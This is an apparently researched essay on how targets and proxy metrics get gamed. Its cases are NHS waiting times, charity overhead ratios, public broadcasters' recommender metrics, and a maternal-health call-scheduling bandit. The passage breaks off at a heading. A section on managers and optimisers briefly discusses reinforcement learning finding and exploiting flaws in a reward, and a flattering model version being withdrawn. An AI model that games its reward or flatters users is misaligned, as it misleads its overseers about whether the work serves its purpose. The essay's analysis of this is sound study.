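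Some of the reported improvement was false. In about a third of ambulance services, staff had "corrected" response times, and graphs from the worst of them show a spike of arrivals at eight minutes and few just after. Nine hospital trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Other managers met targets only technically. Hospitals had to find a bed for emergency patients within 12 hours, so some put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. Some left patients in ambulances outside until they were sure of treating them within four hours of entry, which kept those ambulances from answering other calls. Staff also had wide discretion over which calls were urgent. One service might put fewer than 10 per cent of its emergency calls in the top category and another more than 50 per cent.

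In the most harmful case that Bevan and Hood report, a major hospital met its target for new eye patients without falsifying any records. It did so by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and the true number was probably higher.

Managers can also do less than they could so that planners don raise their next target. Soviet factory directors liked to beat the plan by a little but never by a lot for this reason. Bevan and Hood cite evidence of this "ratchet effect" in NHS cost targets during the 1990s.

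Bevan and Hood's main argument is that when a hospital reports meeting a target, an official cannot tell from the figure which of four things happened. Care may have improved all round, or it may have improved where it was measured and become worse elsewhere. The hospital may have met the target in a way that defeated its purpose, or it may have missed the target and altered the data. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 per cent of emergency patients were in and out within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said they were. Another study found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult intensive care. Nobody audited the waiting-time data systematically, and Bevan and Hood suspect that ministers preferred not to check.

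### The case for the targets

Scotland and Wales took over their own health services in 1999 and increased spending as England did, but they did not rank or shame hospitals. Researchers could therefore compare them with England to examine whether English waiting times would have fallen without the ranking and shaming.

Cheating appears to account for only part of the gain in ambulance performance. Bevan and Hamblin report that the most blatant corrections would have added at most 6 per cent to a service's performance, while the real improvement was as much as 20 per cent. Wales had the same eight-minute target, and its service cost more per person than rural English ones. When it failed to meet the target for 75 per cent of calls, officials lowered the requirement to 65 per cent and then to 60, and it missed those as well. However, the doubts about what counted as an urgent call still apply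 to all of the English results.

*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compares changes in waiting times for planned hospital care in England and Scotland. It estimates that England's targets shortened the average wait by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait, which only one patient in ten exceeded, by 55 days. Most of the difference in the average came from longer waits in Scotland. After allowing for a trend common to both countries, the Scottish average rose by about 12 days and the English one barely changed. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that English waits would also have grown without the targets, which similar trends in Wales and Northern Ireland make more plausible. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008) adds that the size of the effect depends on which Scottish and English data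 researchers use, although long waits in England fell relative to Scotland in either case.

Propper and colleagues also looked for damage elsewhere. English hospitals admitted 11 per cent more planned patients than the comparison predicted, and emergency admissions did not fall. Deaths within 30 days of a heart attack admission fell by 2.1 percentage points relative to Scotland, from an average of about 16 per cent. However, when the share of patients about to exceed the limit rose by one percentage point, an average hospital removed 14 more people from its list and suspended 8 more in the quarter, while treating about 40 more. The death rates cover only people whom hospitals treated, so they would not show any harm to those removed from the lists.

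*Naming and shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compared England with Wales and found that the early targets nearly eliminated waits beyond the limit in a typical English hospital. It also found that hospitals at first left newer patients waiting until they, too, approached the limit. Without this, the average wait in the first two years might have been up to a month shorter. Propper and colleagues saw no sign of such delays in their data, apart from an increase of about a day in the shortest waits.

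The emergency departments provide the best evidence that a target can distort care and still save lives. They had to meet a four-hour limit for 98 per cent of patients, later 95 per cent, and managers who missed the target risked dismissal, according to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020) reports that more than one patient in ten left the department in the last ten minutes before the limit. Hospitals admitted 12 per cent more patients to wards, plausibly in some cases only to meet the limit, and the average cost per patient rose by £95. But the average visit was about 20 minutes shorter, and the share of affected patients who died within a year fell from 9 to 8.7 per cent, or about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

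These numbers depend on an estimate of how long patients would have waited without the rule. The pattern of deaths supports them, because mortality fell most for conditions in which minutes matter, such as sepsis and stroke, and did not fall for several cancers. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018), the source of the estimates, attributes the lower mortality to shorter waits rather than extra admissions. An auditor who had seen only the spike before four hours would have correctly reported that staff were gaming the target, but abolishing it could have led to more deaths.

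Targets did better in hospitals than in job centres. *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, a London School of Economics summary of Bevan's research, suggests that targets work when they measure something that matters in itself and that staff cannot easily manipulate. Waiting in pain is bad for a patient whatever happens next, but a trainee's wage on the day she leaves matters mostly as a forecast, and it was a poor one. English hospitals also had much more money to spend, and most of their staff agreed that the waits were a disgrace.

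The threat to managers' reputations probably mattered too. Bevan and Hamblin describe an experiment with 24 hospitals in Wisconsin. Researchers published the quality scores of some hospitals, sent others their scores privately and gave the rest no report. Hospitals in the public group did significantly more to improve. Patients did not switch to better hospitals, and managers had never expected them to. Embarrassment gave managers the incentive to improve that losing customers, and therefore revenue, is supposed to provide in a market.

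### The overhead ratio

Charities in the United States report their spending to the tax authorities as programmes, management or fundraising. The overhead ratio is the share spent on management and fundraising. Donors adopted it because it was free, it covered almost every charity, and it addressed a reasonable fear that their money would pay for office costs. Charity Navigator, which began giving charities star ratings in 2002, relied heavily on financial figures like this one. The BBB Wise Giving Alliance, another rater, still asks charities to spend at least 65 per cent on programmes.

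The overhead ratio is also easy to judge in isolation. In experiments published in 2014, the psychologist Lucius Caviola and colleagues found that people favoured low overheads when they looked at one charity at a time, but tended to choose the more cost-effective charity when they saw two side by side. A donor who reads about a single charity may feel she knows what 8 per cent overhead means, even though she can't tell whether curing 40 people for $10,000 is good.

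A charity scores well on the overhead ratio by spending little on overheads, whatever its spending achieves. One that spends $95 of every $100 on pills that don't work scores better than one that spends $75 on pills that work and $25 on checking that they arrive. In 2009 Ann Goggins Gregory and Don Howard, then at the consultancy Bridgespan, described the result in *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle*. Funders expect unrealistically low overheads, charities cut or disguise theirs to comply, and the figures they then report confirm the funders' expectations. The essay draws on a survey by the Urban Institute and Indiana University, which found charities with broken computers, untrained staff and, in one case, furniture so decrepit that movers refused to touch it. Without working computers, a charity cannot track whether its programmes are effective.

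The same research found that more than a third of the charities it examined reported no fundraising costs, and one in eight reported no management costs. It is implausible that so many raised money at no cost, even though some small charities run on volunteers. Gregory and Howard looked closely at four youth charities that reported overheads of 13 to 22 per cent, and put the true figures at 17 to 35 per cent.

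This is good evidence of misreporting but weaker evidence of harm to beneficiaries. No experiment like the JTPA one measured how much worse off beneficiaries were because donors watched the ratio, and charities that complain about the ratio have an interest in looser rules. Still, the raters changed their minds about the ratio. In 2013 the heads of Charity Navigator, GuideStar and the BBB Wise Giving Alliance published an open letter to donors that called overhead a poor measure of a charity's performance. Charity Navigator has since added scores for impact, leadership and culture, and it keeps programme spending as one item in its score for finance and accountability. Used this way, as a minimum standard, the ratio can still reveal a charity that spends most of its income on fundraising.

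At a charity that runs an AI advice line, the midwife who reviews the answers, the engineer who maintains the logs and the trial that would show whether the line helps anyone can all be counted as overhead. A funder who insists on a low overhead ratio may therefore be cutting the only means of finding out whether the money does any good.

### Managers and optimisers

Reinforcement learning would find the weak points in such targets much faster than managers did. A job centre might try a new way of timing its exits once a year and keep it if the score went up. A training run tries thousands of answers and can settle on tricks that no manager would have thought of or dared to order. Heckman and colleagues warn that officials learn a measure's flaws over time, so whoever designs the incentives must expect to keep revising them. A model can learn to exploit those flaws in days, so a yearly review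 would come too late.

Concerns that no target covers also restrain managers. Bevan and Hood describe how St George's, a London hospital trust, twice reported bad results in its heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the work before the government acted. Its star rating would not have suffered if it had kept quiet. Developers can try to train a model to be candid about its failures, but a reward for return calls will not produce that candour on its own.

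A model has no career to protect, so it has no reason to hold back a good result for fear of a harder target next year, as Soviet directors did, and nobody needs to shame it into trying. This removes some kinds of gaming, but it also makes the English hospitals weaker evidence for training on a simple target. Propper and colleagues suspect that the waiting-time targets worked partly because they gave staff a shared purpose and drew extra effort from them, and a training target has no such effect on a model. The people who run the service do have careers, and they can still choose which figures the funder sees.

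Mistakes are easier to reverse in a model than in a public service. Nobody could restore the eye patients' sight or return a hospital to the way it worked before star ratings, but OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o. A ministry can keep last month's version of an assistant, put the same questions to both versions and ask agronomists which answers they would endorse. Bevan and Hood's advice to keep some uncertainty about what inspectors will check is also easier to follow with a model. Developers can hold back test questions and never use them in training, which is far cheaper than sending inspectors to hospitals unannounced. This protection weakens if they keep releasing whichever version does best on those same questions.

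However, retraining doesn't help if the objective rewards the level of an outcome rather than the program's impact on it. If India's agriculture ministry rewarded Bharati for the harvests of farmers who call, it would credit the assistant with their better land and earlier rain. An algorithm that decides whom to call would have the same incentive as a JTPA caseworker to pick people who were going to do well anyway, and much more data for finding them. Picking those people did little harm in JTPA because most trainees gained about the same amount. It would do more harm on a health line if the mothers who are easiest to reach would have gone to the clinic without a call.

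## How have public broadcasters turned a remit into something an algorithm can follow?

A broadcaster's streaming service records every click, so its staff get far more feedback than those of a health line or a farm advice service. But clicks don't measure some of what the remit requires, such as impartial news and programmes for every part of society. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inform, educate, entertain... and recommend?* (2022), a study of the BBC and six other European public broadcasters, found that they wanted to reach more varied audiences and be useful to everyone, while private firms tried to maximise engagement and keep subscribers. Its first recommendation was to define public service value for the digital age, because engineers can only optimise a recommender for objectives that somebody has specified.

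The BBC has relied mainly on its editors' judgement. ZDF has defined metrics for parts of its remit, and ARD, Germany's largest public broadcaster, has compared several algorithms on real viewers.

### How a recommender works

A recommender is software that picks a few items for each person from a large catalogue, usually in three steps. It first gathers candidates, perhaps a few hundred programmes out of many thousands. It then ranks them by a score, often an estimate of how likely the person is to click. Finally, it re-ranks them by applying rules and adjustments that move or remove items before the person sees the list.

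A broadcaster can build its public duty into any of these steps. If it recommends only what it made or commissioned, it has already applied its editorial standards to every candidate. Its engineers can also add a measure other than clicks to the ranking score, or leave the score alone and correct the list afterwards.

Suppose a viewer has a 10 per cent chance of clicking on one crime drama, 9 per cent on another and 6 per cent on a history documentary. Ranking by clicks puts the two dramas first. A re-ranking rule could subtract from each item's score 0.05 times its similarity to what is already on the list. If the second drama has a similarity of 0.9 to the first, its score falls from 0.09 to 0.045. The documentary, with a similarity of 0.2, falls only from 0.06 to 0.05 and takes second place. The broadcaster gives up about three clicks in that position for every hundred viewers. The 0.05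 determines how many clicks the broadcaster will give up for variety, and it can't be derived from the click data.

### Editors as the test at the BBC

The BBC's recommendations team wrote in 2024 that public service values are hard to measure and that it therefore had "no clearly defined optimization function". The team could not define a measure that rose whenever a recommendation served the remit better, so it used editors' approval as a benchmark.

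Data scientists first compare algorithms on past data for accuracy and for how much of the catalogue each one uses. Editors and product managers help to choose between them, since the most accurate algorithm may leave much of the catalogue unused. Editors then compile a set of deliberately difficult items, including political, legally sensitive and distressing ones, and the data scientists feed it to a prototype. In an internal web tool, editors rate each recommended item on a qualitative scale and can add comments. The team adjusts the algorithm and repeats the exercise until the scores reach a threshold. The recommender must then stay above a quality threshold for several consecutive weeks before the public sees it.

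Many of the adjustments become "business rules", which mostly act at the re-ranking step. For *Public service algorithms*, Iordache, Martin and Johnson (2025) interviewed 16 people at the BBC and at VRT, Belgium's Flemish public broadcaster. The BBC's editorial lead for recommenders described rules that block old items, promote others and hold back programmes about suicide or eating disorders unless they are highly relevant. Blocking such programmes altogether would be less risky for the BBC but would hide them from people looking for them.

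In this system, recommendations must meet a minimum standard of editorial quality. Once a recommender was live, the BBC still judged it by click-through rate, the share of recommendations that people click, a measure its own team considered naive. The earlier suggestion was the reverse, to set a minimum for usage, but either arrangement can work if the minimum is right. The weak point at the BBC is that editors consider breadth mainly in samples, so they may never notice a viewer who gets an acceptable crime drama every evening for six months.

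The BBC's managers also disagree with some academics about what the remit requires. Its chief product officer told Iordache and colleagues that a public service algorithm involves a "trade-off between growth and breadth", and that growth comes first, so the BBC should find out what people like before showing them more of the range. The BBC must serve all audiences, and it can't broaden the tastes of people who have left for Netflix. This is the argument for usage again, and it has some force. But someone has to decide when to shift from growth to breadth, and a team that measures success by clicks has little reason to do so.

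### ZDF's four metrics

ZDF has tried to measure breadth. *Translating the Public Service Media Remit into Metrics and Algorithms* (2022), a talk from the broadcaster, acknowledges that there is no easy way to measure values directly and proposes "public value metrics" as proxies. Grün (2023) lists four of these metrics in *Personalization@ZDF*. The examples below use simplified formulas and an invented viewer who usually watches crime dramas and football. Her list has five items: a hit crime drama, an obscure Danish crime drama, a popular football match, a little-known film about beekeeping and a little-known opera recording.

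| Metric | ZDF's question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | How much of the catalogue do recommendations use? | 600 of 1,000 programmes appear on at least one viewer's list: 60% |
| Novelty | How often do they include niche content? | The Danish drama, the beekeeping film and the opera: 3 of 5, or 60% |
| Diversity | How varied is the content? | Of the 10 possible pairs on her list, 9 combine different genres: 0.9 |
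| Serendipity | How often do they go beyond known interests? | The beekeeping film and the opera: 2 of 5, or 40% |

Other organisations define the same words differently. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) defines novelty as the likelihood that the user has never seen the item, so even the biggest hit is novel to a new viewer. It also requires serendipity to be a pleasant surprise. *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (2020), a study at a newspaper, balanced an article's unexpectedness against the recommender's confidence that the reader would want it. One simple way to do this is to multiply the two. For a fan of crime dramas, an opera with an unexpectedness of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.1 would score 0.09, while a documentary about prisons with 0.5 on both would score 0.25. Multiplying therefore ranks the documentary above the opera, whereas ZDF's question would rank the opera first.

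Coverage has a different weakness, because it is measured across the whole audience and reveals little about what any one person is shown. At the newspaper, recommendations to all readers together covered more than three quarters of each day's articles, but one reader's top five covered only about 12 per cent. A broadcaster could reach full coverage while showing opera only to opera lovers and football only to football fans.

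ZDF has also changed how its algorithms learn. A recommender trained only on past clicks has no data on programmes it has never shown, so popular programmes tend to stay popular. A "multi-armed bandit" mostly shows what has worked before but sometimes shows something else to test whether people want it. Companies use this exploration to find more hits, and for a public broadcaster it has the further benefit of giving neglected programmes an audience.

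Grün reported two trials. One automated a row of newly available programmes that editors had filled by hand. The other mixed automatic and editorial choices in the most prominent position on the page, using the viewer's audience segment as a guide. In the second trial, about 150 different items appeared in the automated positions each day, and they drew many clicks for their place on the page. The published figures include no comparison group, so it's hard to know whether any individual watched a wider range. ZDF did find that adding some randomness to recommendations improved its usage figures, so variety and usage don't always conflict.

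### The ZDF-Compass

These metrics evaluate a recommender. ZDF built the ZDF-Compass to judge the whole organisation. Riemann (2025) studied it in *A Compass to Navigate the Audience?*, using seven interviews and a set of public and internal documents. ZDF built it mainly because an amendment to the German states' broadcasting treaty requires public broadcasters to report every two years on the quantity and quality of their services. They must also set quality standards and standard procedures for checking them.

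The Compass has four levels. The first is usage, including viewing time, reach and market share, on the reasoning that a programme can't create public value if nobody watches it. The second is quality, which covers trust, diversity, accessibility, relevance to society and effects on the media industry. The third is impact, meaning whether programmes inform, educate, entertain, give practical advice or convey culture. The fourth is whether people accept paying ZDF's share of the broadcasting fee, €4.69 a month at the time of the study, for what they and society get from the broadcaster.

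ZDF measures most of the upper levels with surveys. For impact, it asks viewers whether they agree with statements such as "ZDF helps me better understand the world". ARD relies more on analysing the programmes themselves. ZDF's managers defended surveys as a way to correct an old habit of assuming that whatever the broadcaster made was good. But viewers can misjudge their own understanding, as the students in Turkey who practised with ordinary ChatGPT did. A viewer who feels well informed by a misleading documentary would raise ZDF's impact score. Surveys are better suited to the fourth level, where ZDF wants to know what people think of the fee.

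Besides data from viewers, the second level includes ZDF's counts of awards, partnerships with civic groups and the people who appear on screen. ZDF uses AI for some of the counting. Experts told Riemann that such counts miss how a programme portrays the people it includes.

The difficulties grew when ZDF tried to apply the Compass to individual programmes. In a pilot, managers and editors agreed in advance on a programme's main purpose, such as informing or entertaining, and on which usage figures would count. This stops a team from waiting for the results and then citing whichever figure went up. But the pilot left out the quality level, partly for simplicity and partly because ZDF lacked the data. The omission hurts political programmes most, because much of their value is to society and is measured by indicators that ZDF collects less often.

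Riemann concludes that usage figures still dominate. They arrive first and cost least, and because ZDF set no explicit weights between the levels, no rule stops managers from relying on viewing time. One manager predicted that people would keep saying a show "didn't get good numbers" and had to change. Riemann interviewed mostly managers in early 2024, when the Compass was still in development. The interviews are good evidence about its design but can't show how editors later used it.

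### ARD's live test

ARD's streaming service reaches about 2.7 million people a day. In *Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint*, Hauck, Huber and colleagues (2025) tested three personalised recommendation methods for the service. The simplest, ItemKNN, finds programmes that tend to attract the same viewers and recommends the closest matches to what a person has already watched. ALS represents each viewer and each programme as 600 numbers, which are multiplied and added to predict who watches what. Mult-dae is a neural network that learns to reconstruct a viewing history with parts missing.

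The researchers first ran an offline test, which uses only past data. They trained each method on older viewing records and tested how well it predicted the newer ones. The main score, NDCG, is higher when programmes the person watched appear near the top of a list of ten. A correct programme earns 1 point in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third, and the researchers divide the total by the best possible one. Mult-dae scored highest, by about 5 per cent.

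They then ran a two-week live test in spring 2025, randomly assigning 109,318 registered users to five groups. Three groups, each with 30 per cent of users, tested a different personalised method. The other two had 5 per cent each. One saw selections from a fixed list by editors, and the other saw programmes drawn at random.

| Method | Offline score | Click rate | Playback rate | Coverage | Diversity | From the most popular 2% |
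|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ItemKNN | 0.094 | 3.87% | 49.7% | 78.6% | 0.59 | 79.4% |
| ALS | 0.095 | 3.60% | 45.3% | 70.4% | 0.62 | 80.8% |
| Mult-dae | 0.099 | 3.60% | 44.7% | 74.4% | 0.60 | 84.2% |
| Editors' list | – | 1.20% | 32.7% | 3.6% | 0.64 | 98.0% |
| Random | – | 0.95% | 36.8% | 100.0% | 0.71 | 44.5% |

The playback rate is the average share of a programme that people watched once they started it. The last column is ARD's measure of popularity bias, where lower is better. Higher diversity values are better, although Hauck and colleagues define diversity as the average similarity between the descriptions of recommended programmes. The random list has the highest value, so the published figures are probably one minus the similarity.

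ItemKNN had the worst offline score of the three personalised methods, but it did better than the other two on clicks, playback, coverage and popularity bias. Its lead in clicks could be due to chance, while its lead in playback was statistically clear but modest. ItemKNN took 14 minutes to train on an ordinary processor, compared with almost four hours for Mult-dae on a specialised one.

A method scores well in an offline test by predicting what people watched without its help. If a viewer watches the same crime series every Sunday, predicting this raises the score, even though recommending the series to her changes nothing. The American job centres earned credit in the same way for trainees who would have found work anyway. A live test reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a viewer who clicks on a recommended programme might have found it without the recommendation. A better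 check would be to compare the total viewing of each group in the live test, including what people found without the recommendations.

Hauck and colleagues expected a trade-off between usage and public value, but concluded that ItemKNN serves both. This is largely right among the personalised methods, although ItemKNN had the lowest diversity of them by a small margin. Random selection, in the bottom row of the table, came first on all three public-value measures, yet viewers ignored more than 99 per cent of what it offered. Training an algorithm only to raise coverage and diversity would do nothing to prevent that result. Usage is not a sufficient objective by itself, but the public-value metrics also need to be combined with usage or editorial judgement.

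The result for the editors' list is weaker evidence about editors than it seems. The list stayed the same for two weeks, and each user saw a random part of it, while the personalised methods were retrained every other day. Real editors would have responded to the news. The editors' picks may also be popular partly because editors keep putting them on the front page.

### A taste score and five signals

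Flanders went further than Britain or Germany by writing the objective into a contract. VRT's agreement with the Flemish government for 2021–25 required a recommender that broadens people's tastes. Iordache and colleagues describe VRT's response, a "taste score" that is 0 for someone who watches only one of six categories and 100 for someone who divides her viewing equally among all six. One formula with those endpoints is −100 × Σ *p* ln *p* / ln 6, where *p* is each category's share of her viewing. It would give a score of 39 to a viewer who splits her time equally between two categories.

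The Flemish media regulator reported that between September and December 2022 the score doubled among users who had started with low scores. The taste-broadening algorithm may not have caused all of this increase. Some people score low because they happened to watch a single series that month, and their scores will rise anyway. The regulator also attributed part of the increase to editors' manual choices, and VRT says the score varies over the year. A randomly selected group without the algorithm would have shown how much of the increase it caused.

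A VRT adviser told Iordache and colleagues that a commercial broadcaster would have an easier job because it could offer more of the same. The score also gives everything in a category the same weight. One director complained that a programme about what sport does for a community counts as much as a football match, and wanted to give the community programme more weight.

Swiss researchers have tried to learn such weights from TV schedulers. Maëtz, Guillet and Cavallaro (2026), in *Contextual Scalarisation Thompson Sampling for multi-objective decisions in public media*, built a system that suggests films to schedulers at the French-language broadcaster RTS. It scores each film from 0 to 1 on five signals: likely audience, diversity, novelty, competition from other channels and how soon the rights expire. It then adds the scores, weighting each signal according to the time slot.

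Suppose the system uses just two signals, audience and diversity. Film A scores 0.9 for audience and 0.2 for diversity, and film B scores 0.4 and 0.8. On a Saturday evening, with weights of 0.7 for audience and 0.3 for diversity, A ranks higher, by 0.69 to 0.52. On a Wednesday, with the weights reversed, B ranks higher, by 0.68 to 0.41. The system adjusts its weights after each choice a scheduler makes. Where it has few past choices to learn from, it tries a wider range of weights.

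The researchers replayed 75 past decisions. In 74 of them, the system's ten suggestions included at least one film that met the schedulers' criteria for the slot, compared with 69 for fixed weights that the schedulers had set themselves and 61 for ranking by expected audience. Fixed weights did slightly better than the system at including the exact film that RTS had broadcast, with 15 cases against 14, compared with only two for audience ranking.

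So audience figures alone were a poor guide to what RTS's experts would choose. The advantage over fixed weights is less certain, since it rests on five decisions out of 75 and an easy test. ARD's experience is also a reason to distrust replays. If RTS's schedulers have always neglected some part of the public, a system that learns from their choices will tend to neglect it too. Maëtz and colleagues add that missing or wrong catalogue data could keep a film off the list, which in a public broadcaster might look like censorship.

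### Do the metrics count only what is easy to count?

ARD measures diversity by comparing descriptions of programmes. Five talk shows on five topics would score well even if every guest came from the same party. Interviews with the leaders of two rival parties about the same pension reform would score badly, although a voter might learn more from them. The catalogue already contains the descriptions, but somebody would have to watch the programmes to record which political views they present.

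In *Diversity of What?*, Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024) also warn, in more general terms, that whatever data are available may end up defining diversity. They interviewed twelve people at a broadcaster, a news organisation and a library in the Netherlands, and asked each to choose a diverse set of five from fifteen items. Ideas of diversity varied so much, even in this small group, that the researchers doubt a standard definition will ever emerge.

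Part of the disagreement is about values, and better data would not resolve it. Vrijenhoek and colleagues cite an older distinction between reflection and openness. Under reflection, a party with 40 per cent of the vote gets eight times the attention of a party with 5 per cent, while under openness both get the same amount. A broadcaster cannot move towards both, and a single diversity score does not show which one it chose.

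Vrijenhoek and colleagues recommend that each organisation explain what diversity means in its own system. The best defence of the metrics is that people can argue with them once they are stated. VRT's director could object to how the taste score treats sport because the categories were written down. Anyone can point out that ARD's definition of diversity is backwards. An outsider has much less basis for challenging a BBC editor's low rating of a recommendation on an internal scale.

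The defence depends on disclosure. ZDF publishes "model cards" that describe the data, algorithms and metrics behind its recommendations, and ARD released some of its usage data. But the Ada Lovelace Institute found little effective communication with audiences about where and how broadcasters use recommenders. Disclosure also has to include the weights, because even if ZDF publishes every indicator in its Compass, critics can't tell from the indicators alone how much quality it would give up for another million viewers.

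When training a recommender, it is safer to treat the stated metrics as minimum standards than to maximise them. A broadcaster could reject any recommender that covers less than 70 per cent of the catalogue, choose among the rest using viewers' behaviour, and have editors watch a sample of what viewers were actually recommended over a month. The editors could then catch the five talk shows that satisfied the formula.

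### Chatbots

A chatbot gives one answer, so metrics for the variety of a list don't carry over easily. Broadcasters have so far relied mainly on controlling which sources the chatbot may use, which again applies the remit at the candidate step. *EBU Neo* (Noir, 2025) describes a chatbot from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, that retrieves relevant news stories by the union's members and then composes an answer from them. Sveriges Radio, Sweden's public radio, put a version in its app that draws only on its own journalism, according to *Ask away* (EBU, 2025).

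A chatbot with good sources can still give bad answers, because it can retrieve an old story or summarise a current one wrongly. The technology site The Decoder criticised ChatEurope, a news chatbot whose partners include the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW), for outdated and incorrect answers. DW says its staff have been testing and refining the chatbot since launch.

Published results from 2026 are scarce. The EBU lists a talk on lessons from the Winter Olympics chatbot of SVT, Sweden's public television broadcaster, but only members can watch it. In mid-2025, journalists from 22 public media organisations graded more than 3,000 of AI assistants' answers to news questions and found significant problems in 45 per cent of them. The BBC/EBU toolkit that followed sets out what makes a good answer to a news question, which gives broadcasters the beginnings of a stated standard. The BBC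 and its partners wrote it with other companies' assistants in mind, but a broadcaster could grade its own chatbot by the same criteria, or train a reward model on the journalists' grades.

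## How does a health charity choose a reward, and did it track health?

The Indian maternal health charity ARMMAN aims for healthier mothers and babies, a mission that hardly anyone would dispute. But its staff must decide every week which women to phone, and they learn how a mother and her baby are doing only months later, if at all. The charity and its partners, mostly at Google and Harvard, therefore built a system around whether a woman listened to the charity's recorded messages, which they could observe within days.

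The system is called SAHELI, Hindi for "female friend". Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) report in *Decisions and Deployment* that ARMMAN used it from April 2022 and that it served more than 350,000 mothers. Few systems of this kind are so fully documented in public. The researchers published the reward, tested whether the system raised it, and then surveyed mothers to see whether the extra listening had helped them.

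### From a mission to a reward

The charity's programme, mMitra, sends each woman a one- or two-minute message each week, timed to her stage of pregnancy or her baby's age. About 90 per cent of the women live below the World Bank's poverty line, and roughly 22 per cent drop out within three months. A live call from a health worker can persuade a woman to keep listening or sort out a practical problem, but the staff can phone only a small fraction of the women enrolled.

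The team first tried to predict who would stop listening. *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes models trained on the call records of more than 300,000 women. But about 40 per cent of women listened for no more than 30 seconds in half the calls they answered, so a list of women at risk could be far too long for the staff to work through. The predictions also didn't show whether a call from the staff would keep a woman from dropping out.

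The team then turned to a "restless bandit", a method related to the one ZDF uses to test neglected programmes. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler with many machines and few coins has to choose which arms to pull. In SAHELI, each woman is an arm and each live call is a pull. The bandit is restless because a woman's listening can change even if nobody phones her.

Each week, a woman counts as "engaging" if she listened to at least one automated message for more than 30 seconds, and "not engaging" otherwise. The system earns a reward of 1 for each woman who is engaging and 0 for each woman who is not. Staff can phone up to a fixed number of women a week. For each woman, the model uses four probabilities of engaging next week, one for each combination of whether she is engaging this week and whether staff phone her. The aim is to maximize the total reward over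 many weeks, with later weeks counting slightly less.

Suppose the staff have time for one call and three women to choose from.

| Woman | Chance of listening without a call | Chance with a call | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The second woman gets the call. The third may have dangerously high blood pressure and nobody else to ask, but the reward does not account for either. The system would choose her only if the charity valued a week of her listening more than eight times as much as a week of the second woman's.

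The algorithm gives the first woman low priority because it compares her predicted listening with and without a call. The American job centres could gain by picking people who would do well anyway, but doing so adds almost nothing to the algorithm's expected reward.

### Looking further than next week

A call can keep helping after the first week, and the gains in the table don't include that. Suppose two more invented women, Sunita and Rekha, are not currently listening. Sunita misses messages at random, so her chance of listening next week is 0.5 whatever she did this week. A call raises it to 0.9. Rekha tends to repeat what she did the week before. Her chance of listening is 0.9 if she listened the previous week and 0.1 if she didn't, and a call raises the 0.1 to 0.4.

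Staff who looked only one week ahead would phone Sunita, because her gain is 0.4 and Rekha's is 0.3. But Sunita's gain disappears after that week, while 0.8 (0.9 − 0.1) of Rekha's carries over from each week to the next. Phoning Rekha is therefore worth 0.3 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 0.3/(1 − 0.8) = 1.5 extra weeks of listening.

The Whittle index, which the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed in 1988, turns this reasoning into a priority score. A woman's index is the smallest hypothetical payment, received for each week nobody phones her, that would make the planner indifferent between phoning her and leaving her alone. If later weeks count as much as the current one, and a call does less for a woman who is already listening, the index equals the total just calculated, which is 0.4 for Sunita and 1.5 for Rekha. Each week the staff phone the women with the highest indices.

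This is a shortcut, because finding the best possible schedule would mean considering the combined states of thousands of women, which no practical computer program could do. The index needs one calculation per woman and usually comes close to the best schedule. In simulations in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021), choosing by next week's gain could do worse than choosing at random when some women returned by themselves and others never returned once lost. *A belief-state restless bandit model for treatment adherence* (2026) found in simulation that the index produced 13 to 21 per cent more reward than choosing by next week's gain when staff could reach 5 per cent of patients at a time, but only about 5 or 6 per cent more when they could reach 20 per cent. In its first study, ARMMAN phoned about 3 per cent of the group each week, so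 it had good reason to plan more than a week ahead.

### Predicting well and choosing well

SAHELI estimates the four probabilities from the records of earlier participants and from what women report when they enrol, such as their age, schooling, income, language and whether they own the phone. It has to estimate them because most women never receive a live call, so nobody knows how they would have responded to one.

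In the first version, developers trained a model to predict the probabilities as accurately as possible, then computed the indices from its predictions. But accuracy counts an error the same whether or not it changes who gets a call. Suppose a call would raise three women's chances of listening by 0.05, 0.30 and 0.25. A model that predicts 0.05, 0.26 and 0.28 has an average error of only about 0.02, but it picks the third woman when it should pick the second. Another model predicts 0.20, 0.45 and 0.25 and correctly picks the second woman, even though its average error is 0.10.

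Decision-focused learning trains the model on the quality of the choices its predictions lead to. The model predicts the probabilities, the program computes the indices and draws up a list of calls, and past records provide an estimate of how much listening that list would have produced. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the estimate. These adjustments are tiny, and a tiny change in one woman's index usually leaves the list unchanged, so the estimate would give no information about which way to adjust the parameters. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2022) therefore replaces the strict list with a probability of receiving a call that rises smoothly with the index.

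The researchers compared the methods on ARMMAN's past data, with groups of 639 women and 18 calls a week for seven weeks. They estimated that the two-stage method's 126 calls increased the number of messages women heard by about 15, no better than phoning women at random. They estimated an increase of about 50 for the decision-focused method, although its predictions were slightly less accurate. It also gave only 2.8 per cent of its calls to women who had already given birth, compared with 13 per cent under the two-stage method. It had no rule favouring pregnant women, but calls to them seemed likely to add more listening. A charity that cared especially about newborns might have objected.

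### Did the calls raise listening?

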